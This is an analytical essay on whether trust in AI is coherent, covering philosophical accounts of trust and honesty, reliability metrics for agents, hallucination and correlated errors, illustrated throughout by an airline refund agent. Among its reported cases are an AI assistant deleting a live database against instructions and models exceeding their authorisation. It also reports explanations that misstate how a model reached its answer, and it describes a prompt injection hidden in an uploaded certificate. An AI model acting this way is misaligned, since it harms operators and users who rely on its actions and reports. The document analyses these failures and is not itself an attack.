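Philip Nickel defines trust, in a definition Viehoff quotes, as giving another party discretion over something valuable because one predicts that it will perform and also holds that it ought to. Durán and Pozzi illustrate this with a doctor who lets a system estimate which patients will need intensive care after surgery. She gives it a limited part of her authority and expects it to perform its function.

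This fits AI agents well, because somebody has to decide what an agent may do without asking. If the airline raises the limit on refunds its agent can pay unsupervised from $200 to $500, it gives the agent more discretion. A list of an agent's permissions is therefore a fair record of how far its operator trusts it, provided the operator has both expectations. An airline that dropped human approval only because it couldn't hire clerks would be giving the agent discretion without trusting it. Ferrario and colleagues' definition of simple trust can't distinguish discretion given with trust from discretion given without it.

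Nickel places the duty to make the system work as it should on the people who design and develop it, which avoids treating the system as a moral agent. A doctor who uses the system trusts these people "through the AI application". Durán and Pozzi object that this leaves it unclear whom she trusts. If the developers owe the duty and take the blame, perhaps she trusts only them and not the system.

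Nickel leaves the question open, but the two expectations seem to have different targets. The doctor expects the system to serve its purpose, and she holds people responsible for seeing that it does. She can withdraw one expectation without the other. If she learns that her hospital's patients are very different from the patients the developers tested it on, she may stop using the system but still think the developers are honest and careful. She would be withdrawing discretion from the system itself, which is hard to describe if she had only ever trusted the developers.

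### Trusting the people behind the system

According to Durán and Pozzi, Margit Sutrop argues that talk of trust in AI is about the individuals and institutions that develop, deploy and use it. On this view, people can rely on the system but can trust only the humans behind it. Ryan and other sceptics already accept trust in companies, so Sutrop's argument mainly reinterprets what everyone else says about trusting AI, rather than answering the sceptics.

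Durán and Pozzi object that AI systems learn and adapt, so developers can't always foresee the behaviour that users will experience as a breach of trust. This objection doesn't seem decisive, because developers still choose to release an unpredictable system. Users can trust them to test it, to admit what they don't know and to respond when something goes wrong.

Nguyen's objection is harder to answer. A climber deciding whether to use an old rope isn't wondering about the manufacturer's intentions. Even if the rope was excellent when new, its safety now depends on how people have treated it since. Similarly, knowing how scrupulous an airline is doesn't tell a passenger whether its refund agent has read her fare correctly, so she has to ask about both.

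*Network of AI and trustworthy* (2023), a response to Simion and Kelp, argues that trustworthy AI requires both reliable technology and trustworthiness in the other agents involved. This seems better than Sutrop's view, because it doesn't let a good reputation substitute for a working system. It also rules out the refund agent that wears passengers down, since an airline that wanted such an agent would fail the second requirement however well the software worked.

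### Trusting an AI system as a source of knowledge

Many people use AI systems mainly to find things out. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a paper from Google DeepMind and Google Research, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) ask what would justify believing such a system. They propose three grounds: competence, falsifiability and "epistemically virtuous" behaviour, meaning the habits of a good inquirer.

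Besides answering test questions correctly, a competent system should be able to tell established fact from inference, opinion and speculation, and to explain why experts disagree. It also has to keep its knowledge current. For example, if it learns that there is a new pope, it should reconsider what it says about the Catholic Church's views on certain issues. When it gets information from other AI agents, it has to judge how reliable they are. Marchal and colleagues want agreed thresholds of competence for each field before developers deploy these systems widely, with experts supervising the tests. If a system comes to know more than the experts, they will have no correct answers to check it against and will have to judge qualities of its reasoning, such as consistency and testability.

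A falsifiable claim is stated in a way that would let someone show it to be wrong. The system should state its evidence, how it weighed conflicting sources and what would change its conclusion. The refund agent might quote the bereavement rule it applied and add that the answer would be different for a ticket bought through a travel agency. The explanation must also match how the system reached its answer. Marchal and colleagues cite research in which models' written reasoning was a plausible justification for an answer they had already reached.

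A passenger who looks up the rule is verifying the agent's answer, but one who doesn't may still reasonably trust it if she knows that other people do look, and that the airline hears about it when the agent is wrong. Marchal and colleagues point out that peer review and penalties for dishonesty similarly support a human expert's credibility, and conclude that trustworthiness comes partly from the institutions around a source. Two equally accurate systems could therefore deserve different amounts of trust if people regularly check only one of them for errors.

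The virtues they have in mind include truthfulness, humility about the limits of one's knowledge and willingness to revise a belief. They think a system that reliably behaves in these ways does the same job as a virtuous person, whatever is going on inside it. For many purposes this is probably enough. Someone who only wants to know whether a fare is refundable has little reason to care about the motives behind a correct answer. It is less clear that behaviour alone could amount to honesty.

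### Why honesty may depend on trust

*Honesty and Its Limits* defines an honest act as one that gives another person objective reasons to trust the agent to cooperate in whatever they are doing together. This differs from accuracy, since someone who makes an innocent mistake is still honest. An accurate answer can also be dishonest. In an example the paper takes from Coleman and Kay, John asks his new girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. Her answer is true but dishonest, because she went on a date with him the night before.

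One argument is that trusting someone, as opposed to relying on them, is a way of treating them as a person. Honesty gives people reasons for trust, so on this view it makes sense to call an AI system honest or dishonest only if it is appropriate to treat it as a person. Calling a system accurate, as one might call a calculator accurate, does not depend on this condition.

The paper takes no position on whether any AI system could qualify, but it finds an inconsistency in one proposal for making AI safe. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues want to build a "Scientist AI" that has no agency, and they want its honesty to guarantee its safety. If persons must be agents, such a system could be neither honest nor dishonest. Bengio's group would do better to argue that it is a reliable tool that reports the correct probabilities given its data and assumptions. Anthropic's constitution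 for its Claude models avoids this inconsistency because it discusses Claude as if it were a person, which may or may not be the right way to treat Claude.

All this depends on the first step, and the paper concedes that if Simion and Kelp are right about tools, its concept of honesty could apply to a Scientist AI. Many AI researchers also mean something simpler by "honesty". Under the definition the paper attributes to Evans and colleagues, a system is honest if it believes whatever it states. To apply that definition, researchers still have to work out what a system believes, but not whether it is a person.

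The simpler definition does miss cases like Mary's. Suppose the refund agent correctly tells a bereaved passenger that her fare is non-refundable, but doesn't mention that the airline gives vouchers in such cases. The agent has said only what it believes, and it would pass a test of accuracy. The airline could require the agent to mention vouchers, and test for that, without using the word "honest". But the airline would have to think of every such omission in advance, whereas people expect an honest clerk to notice what they need to know.

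How much a clerk should volunteer also depends on whom the clerk works for. *Honesty and Its Limits* argues that the social roles of AI systems are poorly specified, so it is unclear what standards of honesty apply to them. An adviser the passenger had hired would have to mention the voucher. It is less obvious how much an airline's representative must volunteer, and a passenger typing into a chat window may not know which one she is dealing with.

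### Which disagreements are about words

The two camps can reach opposite conclusions about the same case. If Kant's neighbours relied on his walks without a thought, they trusted him by Nguyen's account but only relied on him by Baier's. But both camps agree about what the neighbours did and expected. Viehoff argues that people can partly choose what a concept covers, and that if everybody adopted and understood the same definition of trust, it wouldn't matter which one they chose. Most of the sceptics' dispute with Ferrario and colleagues is likewise about what to call trust. No decision at the airline would change if the refund manager said "I rely on the agent without monitoring it" instead of "I trust it".

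Some disagreements are about facts, so agreeing on a definition of trust would not settle them. One is whether a language model takes more care when somebody is counting on it. Another is whether talk of trusting AI will erode the deeper trust that patients have in doctors, an effect researchers could look for. Durán and Pozzi attribute this worry to DeCamp and Tilburt.

Other disagreements are about values. Analysing the word "trust" won't settle who should pay when a system causes harm that its developers couldn't have foreseen. The two sides are closer on the broader question of responsibility than they sound, since Nickel and Sutrop, like Ryan, place the duty on people. They may still differ over Hatherley's worry that patients will come to depend on such systems instead of on their doctors, because someone who fully accepts Simion and Kelp's account could still consider that a loss.

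The choice of words can also matter, because people don't share a definition of trust. Viehoff points out that sceptics have overlooked what their view implies about distrust. If the sceptics are right, a passenger who says she doesn't trust the refund agent should say instead that it is unreliable. But her complaint may be that the agent is very reliable at doing what the airline wants. Ryan would tell her to direct that complaint at the airline, which is reasonable, although she may have no way of knowing whether the airline asked for this behaviour or bought it from a vendor without noticing.

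## How probabilistic AI systems fail

An airline that depends on a refund agent needs to know the agent's failure profile, which covers how often it fails, when, how predictably and how badly, and whether its failures occur together. A success rate measures only how often the agent fails.

### Two agents with the same success rate

If an agent succeeds at a task 90% of the time and its attempts are independent, it has a 0.99999 chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts (1 − 0.1⁵) and about a 0.59 chance of succeeding all five times (0.9⁵). Researchers call these probabilities pass@5 and pass^5, respectively. A programmer who can run an agent five times and keep whichever version passes the tests cares about pass@5. Pass^5 matters more to an airline that uses an agent to issue refunds, because it can't discard the bad attempts once the refunds have been issued.

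Another agent might also score 90% by always handling nine kinds of request correctly and always failing on the tenth. For a request picked at random, its chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts is 0.9, and so is its chance of succeeding all five times. This agent is much easier to manage, because the airline can identify the tenth kind of request and send it to a clerk.

Real agents fall somewhere between the two. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the evaluation organisation METR, gives an example from software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. An agent running on GPT-5, a 2025 model, always succeeded at about a third of these tasks, always failed at another third, and succeeded only some of the time on the rest.

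### Measuring reliability separately from accuracy

The most detailed study of these differences is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton. They surveyed how industries such as aviation and nuclear power assess their systems, and drew on those methods to define twelve measures for AI agents. They then applied the measures to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026.

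Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, which require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service, and its airline tasks include issuing refunds and changing bookings. They used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. They ran every task five times, with the temperature at zero where the model allowed it, so that most of the variation they saw came from sources such as rounding.

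Consistency is the first of their four dimensions. If pₜ is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at task t, and there are T tasks, then:

outcome consistency = (1/T) × Σ (2pₜ − 1)²

A task's consistency score is 1 if the agent succeeds every time or fails every time, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. An agent that approves a valid refund in three runs out of five scores 0.04 on that task. Over many runs, an agent with an independent 90% chance of success on every task would score 0.64, while an agent that always fails the same tenth of tasks and always completes the rest would score 1. Using only five runs somewhat overstates an erratic agent's consistency, since one that succeeded by coin toss would average 0.2 instead of 0. Other consistency measures compare the agent's actions, their order and the resources it uses across runs.

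Robustness is accuracy under altered conditions divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1. To alter the conditions, Rabanser and colleagues had a language model rephrase each instruction in five ways, made the agents' tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed details such as field names and date formats.

To measure predictability, they asked the agent after each task how confident it was. They then sorted the N answers into B groups by stated confidence. If group b contains n_b answers, with average confidence c_b and actual success rate y_b, then:

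calibration error = Σ (n_b/N) × |y_b − c_b|

Suppose the refund agent reports 95% confidence on 600 requests and gets 90% of them right, then reports 70% on another 400 and gets 70% right. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.03. Rabanser and colleagues subtract the error from 1, so that higher scores are better.

An agent can be well calibrated and still give the airline no help in finding its mistakes. If the agent reports 98% confidence on all 10,000 requests and gets 98% right, its calibration is perfect, but its confidence scores don't distinguish the 200 wrong payments from the rest. Discrimination measures how well confidence separates successes from failures. It is the share of pairs, each with one success and one failure, in which the agent gave the success the higher confidence. With good discrimination, a clerk could read only the least confident tenth of decisions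 and still find most of the mistakes, at a cost of $4,000 a month instead of $40,000 for reading them all. The Brier score penalises both poor calibration and poor discrimination.

The fourth dimension is safety, defined narrowly as how often an agent breaks its rules and how much harm results. Another language model judged both, rating violations from 0.25 for low severity to 1 for high. Rabanser and colleagues average the other three dimensions into an overall reliability score but leave safety out. An agent that behaved safely 99% of the time and did catastrophic harm the other 1% would still look good on average.

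### What improved and what did not

Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved only a little, while accuracy rose much faster. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, where tasks are more open-ended. Reasoning models, which produce intermediate working before they answer, were generally more reliable than others, but their reliability also lagged behind their accuracy.

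Calibration and rule-following improved most. Recent models' stated confidence came much closer to their success rates, especially for Anthropic's Claude models. Recent models also broke far fewer rules, and most of the remaining violations were of low or moderate severity. The most common violation on τ-bench was charging or refunding the wrong amount, the failure that would most worry an airline with a refund agent.

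Consistency improved little. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every run. They tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but in a different order, and sometimes used very different amounts of computing on the same task. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model can find more ways to approach a task.

Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA, where some of the most recent models did worse than their predecessors. An airline using a recent model may therefore get a better estimate of how many decisions are wrong without a better idea of which ones.

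Most models were robust to broken tools and reformatted data, but many, oddly, still did worse when someone reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. The newest models improved modestly on this.

Conventional software is not normally inconsistent in this way. Aviation standards require flight-critical programs to behave deterministically, and a bug is much easier to find and fix if it appears every time an engineer enters the same data. Human experts do vary, and a tired clerk may refuse a claim they would have approved that morning. But the clerk can often remember earlier decisions, whereas an agent that starts each conversation afresh has no record of them unless the airline supplies one.

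### How far the measurements can be trusted

Two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and 26 airline tasks are too few to measure small differences between models reliably. Rabanser and colleagues tested only one scaffold (the software that connects the model to its tools) per benchmark, and a different one might give different results. The language model that judged safety can make mistakes. Setting the temperature to zero may overstate the reliability of agents that work best at a higher setting. The choice of measures is partly subjective, since consistency is undesirable in some uses, such as brainstorming, where a perfectly consistent tool would produce the same ideas every time.

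The faulty τ-bench tasks show how much a benchmark's errors can affect its results. Rabanser and colleagues compared the 26 sound tasks with the full set of 50 and found that nearly every agent looked more predictable on the sound ones. An agent that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a given period under given conditions. Rabanser and colleagues don't claim to measure this probability. For an AI agent, it is often unclear what counts as a failure, nobody can list the requests it will receive, and the websites and tools around it keep changing. Aviation certification aims for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. An agent would need about 3,000 consecutive independent successes just to show, with 95% confidence, that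 it fails less than once in a thousand tasks, and the result would apply only to tasks like those in the test.

### Whether capability makes reliability redundant

Imperfect agents with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways, so reliability is worth measuring separately. One objection is that a capable enough agent will also be reliable, since an agent that never fails is perfectly consistent and can always report complete confidence. Rabanser and colleagues accept this, but reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve.

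The objection has some merit even when accuracy is below 100%. If an agent's success rate on each attempt rises from 90% to 99.9%, its chance of succeeding five times in a row rises from 0.59 to 0.995, so inconsistency becomes rare without anyone working on it. Scores on some benchmarks are approaching this level. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the newer model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. But an airline whose agent got 99.9% of 10,000 monthly requests right would still have ten failures a month. The airline would also need to know whether each failure cost $150 or exposed other passengers' records, which accuracy doesn't measure.

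Results from newer models support the finding that rule-following can improve quickly. OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they would exceed what they were authorised to do. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in production, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI built this test after a particular incident, so GPT-6 Astra's result is good evidence about similar situations but weaker evidence about others.

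Results on everyday work are weaker. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two that lead its index of general capability. The test measured the quality of the work, so it doesn't show whether these models have become more consistent.

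### Time horizons at different success rates

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, shows how much the length of task a model can complete depends on the success rate required. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the model would complete half the time. METR times skilled people on software tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives an 80% chance of success. The AI itself usually works for much less time than either figure.

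By May 2026 the best models had nearly outgrown METR's time-horizon test, and METR warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that public models were improving rapidly at work relevant to AI research and getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that take people far longer, and some capabilities were still improving exponentially. On METR's original plot, the length of task that leading models could complete had doubled every four months.

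Time horizons are much shorter at an 80% success rate than at 50%. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, METR's first estimates were 14 hours 30 minutes at 50% and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%. METR later corrected a statistical mistake, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 50% horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend.

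The exact ratio between the two horizons deserves some caution. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks taking two minutes. A small gain in ability could therefore move an 80% horizon within that range by many minutes.

Software tasks with automatic scoring are also tidier than most jobs. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares an extrapolation of METR's trend with data from real work inside AI companies. The extrapolation gives a task length of 26.7 hours at 80% success, which is 133 times OpenAI's own estimate (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). The gap is too large to ignore, though some of it may come from tasks that nobody could finish as described, which sharply lower an 80% horizon.

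METR's November update also included tasks that depend on judgment. Newsroom America reports that AI models designed evaluations for METR staff, who found none of them useful, and that models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Developers can train a model more easily on tasks where a computer can check the answer, so progress on those tasks may be a poor guide to performance on work that is harder to check.

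Human experts also fail at long tasks, but METR's original method averaged only the successful human attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculates that accounting for the failed attempts would raise the models' time horizons by 28% to 47%.

### Confident wrong answers

Rabanser and colleagues describe a real case much like the refund desk. A customer asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him, without expressing any doubt, that he could claim the discount up to 90 days after the ticket was issued, even if he had already travelled. He bought a full-fare ticket to a family funeral, and the airline then refused the refund because its actual policy ruled out claims after travel.

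Researchers call confident falsehoods of this kind hallucinations. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) traces them to two stages of a model's development. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to produce text like its training data. To do this without error, it would have to tell true statements from equally plausible false ones. Where no pattern in the data separates them, the model will sometimes produce the false ones. For example, a model might learn from thousands of refund policies how airlines phrase their rules, but not whether one small airline allows 30 days or 60.

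The second stage explains why the problem persists. Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 10% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.1 points on average and admitting ignorance earns none. Developers who want high scores therefore end up with models that guess, much as students do in exams. If benchmarks deducted three points for a wrong answer, guessing would raise the average score only when the chance of being right was above 75%. Kalai and colleagues recommend changing the scoring of the main benchmarks so that wrong answers lose points. They think adding more tests for hallucination won't do enough while the leading benchmarks still reward guessing.

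Training on human ratings can add to the problem. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a model trained to earn high ratings learns to sound sure.

Some researchers think that hallucination can't be eliminated. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the correct answer on every possible input. The proof doesn't establish how often a model will be wrong on the questions people actually ask, so it doesn't rule out large improvements. The same paper cites evidence that larger models can judge their own answers reasonably well on multiple-choice and true/false questions. Together with the improved calibration that Rabanser and colleagues found, this suggests that models often have some usable signal of doubt, even when their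 answers don't show it.

Human experts bluff too, but a refund clerk who invents a rule risks a complaint and a difficult talk with a manager. Conventional software is usually less likely to invent an answer. If a database has no record of a booking, it normally returns nothing or an error message. It can also return a wrong figure without warning, but usually because somebody entered bad data or wrote a faulty program, and an engineer can trace the cause.

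### Errors that different models share

An airline might have another company's model check its agent's payments for mistakes. Suppose the second model catches 90% of wrong payments when tested on its own. If the two models' errors are independent, 20 of the 200 wrong payments each month will get through, costing $3,000. But if the second model misreads the same fare rules as the first and misses half of the wrong payments, 100 will get through, costing $15,000.

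Different models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on two public collections of benchmark results and a set of résumé ratings. One pair of models, from Google and the company Writer, were both wrong on about 22% of the questions in one collection, and they gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of those questions. The paper found no publicly stated connection between the two models. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors, so replacing both models with better ones would reduce the number of mistakes but might increase the share that both models make.

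An earlier comparison, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 of its models got wrong. Each question had nine wrong options. If the models had picked among these at random, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular one. On one question all 37 chose the same wrong answer, and on six others 36 of them did. The answer key may be wrong on some of these questions, which would make the models' mistakes look more alike than they are.

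Shared errors also occur outside AI. Every copy of a conventional program contains the same bugs, and doctors who trained from the same textbook may all have learned the same mistake. But a second opinion from a different company's AI isn't necessarily independent, although people tend to expect second opinions to be.

### Hostile input

All these error rates come from ordinary requests and accidental faults. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately left attacks out of their tests. An attacker chooses inputs to make the system fail, and can keep trying. If an agent rejects a false claim nine times in ten, and each attempt is independent, a passenger who submits it five times has a 41% chance of getting it approved at least once. With 50 attempts, the chance is above 99%. The passenger can also reword the claim, and the models' sensitivity to harmless rephrasing suggests that this will sometimes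 help.

Attackers can also hide instructions in material that an agent reads, a technique called prompt injection. A passenger might upload a medical certificate that includes an instruction to approve the claim. The model receives the airline's rules and the certificate's text as one sequence of tokens, so it may follow that instruction. In conventional databases, text typed into a form can similarly run as a command. Engineers can prevent this by sending commands and data to the database separately, but language models have no equally firm separation.

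A persuasive caller can also talk a human clerk into breaking the rules, but the clerk would probably become suspicious by the fifth attempt, and would find it strange if a medical certificate contained instructions for the clerk. An attacker who finds wording that works on the agent can reuse it in every conversation the airline's software will accept until somebody notices.

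## Whether trust is a coherent goal for systems that fail this way

Companies and governments often say they want people to trust AI. If trusting a system means checking it less, and the system can fail badly without warning, this goal may be self-defeating, because they could achieve it only by persuading people to drop checks they need.

### The incoherence argument

The argument can be set out in four steps.

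1. Trusting a system involves ceasing to check it, or at least checking it less.
2. Ceasing to check is reasonable only if the system's failures are rare, foreseeable or mild.
3. The failures of current AI systems are none of these.
4. Therefore nobody can reasonably trust such a system, and a designer who aims for reasonable trust in it is aiming at something that can't exist.

The argument starts from the familiar view that checking displaces trust. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) traces this view to Luhmann, who thought people trust so that they don't have to work out every possible outcome.

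Perret and colleagues studied when it is better to stop checking, using a mathematical model in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Players must pay a fee to find out what the other did. A trusting player checks every round until the partner has built up a good enough record, then checks only occasionally. If the trusting player then has a 10% chance of checking each round, a partner who starts cheating will get away with it for about ten rounds on average. Even so, trust helped cooperation when monitoring was expensive and the temptation to cheat was high. It also helped when players sometimes cheated by accident. A player who checks every round and copies the partner's last move will retaliate after a single slip, and cooperation breaks down, whereas a trusting player often doesn't notice the slip. However, the model limits the loss from any single mistake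 to a fixed amount.

Checking everything can also cause failures. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) measured how much AI agents reduced their costly checks on a teammate with a good record. The more capable models checked 60–85% less than the same models without memory. Agents that kept checking everything hesitated longer and were more likely to fail through indecision than through misplaced trust.

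The second step requires only one of its three conditions, and at the refund desk it is enough that the errors are mild. Checking a request costs $4 and saves $2.70 on average (90% of 2% of $150). The airline should therefore stop checking every request, even though 200 wrong payments a month are not rare and nobody can predict which payments will be wrong.

The third step is therefore true of many uses, but not all. Practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* broadly agreed that a trustworthy system consistently does what it should and nothing else. The study finds a "fundamental tension" between this definition and how generative AI works. One respondent compared AI to a "genius junior engineer" whose work needs constant checking. The measurements of inconsistency and misplaced confidence support that description. Some failures are also severe. Rabanser and colleagues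 cite an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

### Three senses of trust

The argument is strongest against trust as an unquestioning attitude. Nguyen describes crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes, where it would be foolish not to test the ground before each step. An agent that fails unpredictably is like that field, except that its wrong answers often look as reliable as its right ones. But Nguyen also points out that people don't have enough attention to question everything. A passenger who questioned every answer from the refund agent would save little effort over reading the fare rules herself. Designers can avoid encouraging unquestioning trust where mistakes are serious, but they should still expect some of it.

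Trust between people doesn't always follow the second step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes "therapeutic trust", as when parents leave teenagers in charge of the house, thinking they may well abuse that trust but hoping it will make them more responsible. This can be reasonable even if a failure is likely and unpleasant. The airline has this reason to trust its refund agent only if doing so would make the agent behave better.

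*Is hallucination really why AI cannot be trusted?* gives a different explanation of why trust between people doesn't carry over to AI. People can't see into each other's minds either, so something else must make trust possible. The essay's hypothesis is that groups automatically notice and punish bad conduct, through guilt, reputation and anger. It cites experiments by Fehr and Gächter in which people spent money to punish cheats and got nothing back, and cooperation collapsed when punishment was unavailable. On this account, such punishment doesn't work on an AI system because it has nothing to lose.

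The hypothesis explains why people can trust strangers, but it may put the limits of trust in the wrong place. If the refund agent cheats passengers, they can complain, sue the airline or fly with someone else, and the airline can replace the agent. A passenger who gets her money back may not care that the correction came from outside the agent. But that correction comes after the bad decision, whereas a clerk's guilty conscience can prevent one.

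The argument is weakest against trust that varies by task. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers think the basic form of trust is trusting someone to do a particular thing, such as trusting a neighbour to water the plants but not to look after a child. A few disagree, partly because an infant seems to trust its mother without any task in mind. The majority view is more useful for AI, because "Should people trust AI?" has no sensible answer until someone specifies the task, such as paying an airline's refunds below $200 unchecked.

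*Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) applies this to agents that write software. If a developer reads a patch (a small change to a program) before accepting it, the patch mainly needs to be correct and fit the surrounding code. If the agent commits the same patch without review, the developer also needs evidence about how bad a failure would be and whether the agent behaves consistently, since nobody may notice a subtle mistake until the program fails in use. The framework is conceptual, and experiments have not yet validated it.

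Tasks are hard to grade separately when one agent's output becomes another's input. V and colleagues give the example of an assumption in a design document. The assumption does no harm while the agents are still discussing the design, but once another agent writes code based on it, it is hard to remove, and later agents will treat it as settled. A developer who approved the design and never reread it still depends on it through the code. The computer scientist Ken Thompson made a similar point about compilers, the programs that translate human-written code into a form a machine can run. Anyone who runs a compiled program also relies on the compiler, which they usually can't inspect.

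When trust is graded this way, it is a coherent goal only for tasks that meet the second step's condition. The argument can then be used to test whether trust is a coherent goal for a particular task.

### Forecasts, medicines and fallible clerks

The best reply to the argument is that people already depend on many things that fail unpredictably, including each other. A forecast of a 30% chance of rain doesn't tell people whether it will rain, but if rain follows about 30% of such forecasts, people can use them to decide when to carry an umbrella. A doctor often can't tell which patients a medicine will help. If it helps 60% of patients, and patients' results are independent, a hospital treating 1,000 people can expect it to help roughly 570 to 630.

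This reply shows that chance alone isn't the problem. If each of the refund agent's 10,000 decisions has an independent 2% chance of being a wrong payment, the airline will make about 170 to 230 wrong payments nearly every month. It can budget about $30,000 for them and carry on.

A second agent might usually make no mistakes but have a 2% chance each month of developing a fault that makes every payment wrong. Its long-run error rate and average loss would be the same as the first agent's. But it would also have a 78% chance of getting through its first year without an error (0.98¹²), by which time the airline would probably have stopped checking. When the fault appeared, the airline would lose $1.5 million in a month. Both agents fail by chance, but only the first agent's record is a good guide to next month's losses.

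Real agents probably fall somewhere in between. If one model decides every request, a rule it misreads affects every passenger the rule applies to, whereas a clerk's misreading affects only the passengers that clerk serves. A new version can also change the agent's behaviour everywhere at once. Berthold, in an essay on learning to trust AI, points out that the "brain" someone trusted yesterday may be a different one today, so the earlier record may no longer apply. Rabanser and colleagues take from safety engineering the principle that predictable failures are better than surprising ones, even if the surprising ones are rarer. That seems right when the rare failures could be severe. If a failure never costs more than $150, the airline should prefer whichever agent fails less often.

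Human mistakes are also more familiar. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, observe that people tend to err at the edges of their knowledge, make related mistakes together, and get worse when tired. Someone who is bad at calculus will often say so. Institutions have built safeguards around these patterns, such as rotating casino dealers and counting surgical instruments after an operation. The language models of early 2025 made mistakes seemingly at random and with full confidence, so a model might be as likely to assert that cabbages eat goats as to get a calculus problem wrong.

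Some of this contrast has faded as models' calibration has improved, although their confidence is still an uneven guide to which answers are wrong. Schneier and Sanders also acknowledge that rewording a question can change a model's answer just as it can change the result of an opinion poll. Machines can also be checked in ways that people would find intolerable, such as by asking the same question many times in slightly different words.

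Berthold adds that people come to trust a colleague partly because the colleague warns them when a report is less certain than usual. AI explanations can be a poor substitute for such warnings. In one example, an AI system identified where a photograph was taken and gave a convincing explanation based on the light and the objects in view, but the logs showed that it had read the location from data stored in the image file.

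Strange mistakes matter when they get past safeguards that would have caught a person's mistakes, but they are not worse than familiar ones in themselves. Berthold writes that most autonomous cars on the road are already much safer than human drivers, though they sometimes make outrageous mistakes. If so, a passenger should usually prefer the autonomous car, because the number of crashes matters more than whether people can understand them.

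### The theorem of Panigrahy and Sharan

A mathematical result seems to support a stronger version of the incoherence argument. In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove that no AI system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning at the same time, as they define those terms.

- A system is **accurate** if it never makes a false claim. It may always answer "don't know".
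- A group of people **trusts** a system if everyone in the group assumes that it is accurate. The assumption can come from a proof, from testing or from a mistake.
- A system has **human-level reasoning** if, whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some chance above zero of solving it too.

The proof uses the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Running the program doesn't always give the answer, because a program that is still running after a week might stop the next day. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no single procedure can give the right answer for every program.

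Let A be an AI system that judges whether programs stop. In the simplest version of the proof, A always finishes and always gives the same answer to the same question. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program, here called G, that consults A about G itself:

1. Ask A whether G stops.
2. If A answers "yes", run forever.
3. If A gives any other answer, stop.

If A answered "yes", G would run forever and the answer would be false. An accurate A therefore can't answer "yes", which means G stops. Answering "no" would then also be false, so A must answer "don't know". But anyone who assumes A is accurate can follow this reasoning and conclude that G stops. They have solved a problem that A can't solve, so A doesn't have human-level reasoning.

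The last part requires trust. Without it, a person can prove only that G stops *if* A is accurate. A can't use the same assumption to answer the question, because answering "yes" would make the answer false. Retraining A to handle G doesn't avoid the result, since the same method produces another such program for the retrained system.

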